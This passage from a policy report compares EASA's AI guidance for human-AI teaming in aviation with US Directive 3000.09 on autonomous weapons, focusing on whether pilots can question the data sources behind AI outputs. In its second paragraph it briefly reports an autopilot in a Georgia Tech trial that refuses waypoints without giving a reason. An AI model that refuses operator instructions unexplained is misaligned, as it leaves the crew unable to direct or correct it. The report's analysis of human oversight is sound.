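The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its AI guidance as a concept paper. Issue 02, the latest final version, sorts systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 covers human-AI teaming, in which the system can make decisions under human oversight. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA splits level 2 into cooperation (2A), where the system helps the user reach her own goal, and collaboration (2B), where the two work towards a shared goal. A drone that chooses how to carry out a pilot's order would resemble a level 2 system, although EASA's rules cover civil aircraft and would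 not apply to a military wingman.

For such teams, the guidance includes objectives on shared awareness, explanation, cross-checking and the handling of a rejected proposal. Suppose a system advises an airliner's crew to divert to another airport. Shared awareness requires the crew and the system to have the same understanding of the weather and fuel. An explanation gives the reason for choosing that airport, and a cross-check lets one partner confirm the other's decision. If the captain rejects the airport, the system has to respond usefully. An autopilot that refuses waypoints without giving a reason, like the one in the Georgia Tech trial, would fit poorly with these objectives.

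These objectives mainly concern what the system concludes and how the partners discuss it. "Thunderstorm at the destination" is a clear explanation, but the captain can't tell from it whether the system relied on the aircraft's radar or a three-hour-old forecast. Similarly, she may reject an airport because the town lacks a hospital that a passenger needs. If the system registers only her refusal, it could propose another town without a hospital, so it would have to ask for her reason. Under the guidance, designers should explain the system's outputs, but that doesn't by itself let the crew question the sources behind them.

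None of this guidance is binding. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a Proposed Issue 03, which adds level 3 systems that may operate with no person present. EASA (2026) still called it "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference.

In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace describes it as guidance for level 1 and level 2 systems, with a second proposal to follow in 2026 for the separate fields of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* explains that this work responds to the EU AI Act. The Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft through aviation rules such as these. The first proposal consists of detailed specifications, guidance and "acceptable means of compliance". Even after EASA adopts them, such means are only one accepted way to meet a rule, and a manufacturer may propose another.

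### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for weapons with autonomous functions. It is binding within the department, but it is internal policy rather than an act of Congress. It requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give transparent feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern how the system is working, so an interface could meet them without showing what data a track is based on.

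Another clause comes closer to addressing provenance by calling for "data sources that are transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), who annotated the directive for the Center for a New American Security, notes that this was new in 2023 and links it to the difficulty of explaining deep learning systems. "Data sources" could therefore mean the images used to train a classifier or the radar behind a track on the pilot's screen, and the pilot needs to know about the radar. The "relevant personnel" could also be engineers who audit the system weeks after a flight. The directive goes further than the European guidance in requiring transparent sources, but it doesn't clearly give the operator a way to question them before she fires.

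The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a wingman that carries only sensors would seem to fall outside it, even if a crewed fighter fires based on its tracks.

For armed aircraft, the approval required depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action, and most such systems need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected and doesn't need this approval, although the clauses on interfaces and data sources still apply. The test pilot expects people to keep control of target selection and weapons, which would make the wingmen semi-autonomous. But the definition still allows the software to find, identify and prioritise targets for the operator. She could then select a target, as the rule requires, knowing only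 what the agent has shown her about it.

These clauses may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggested the update could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

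In the F-35 demonstration, the pilot received the drone's tracks, but the accounts describe no way for the pilot to ask about their origin, age, independence or reliability. They also describe no way for any of the drones to question a pilot. None of these flights compared pilots who could ask such questions with pilots who couldn't, so the effect on pilots' decisions is still unknown.
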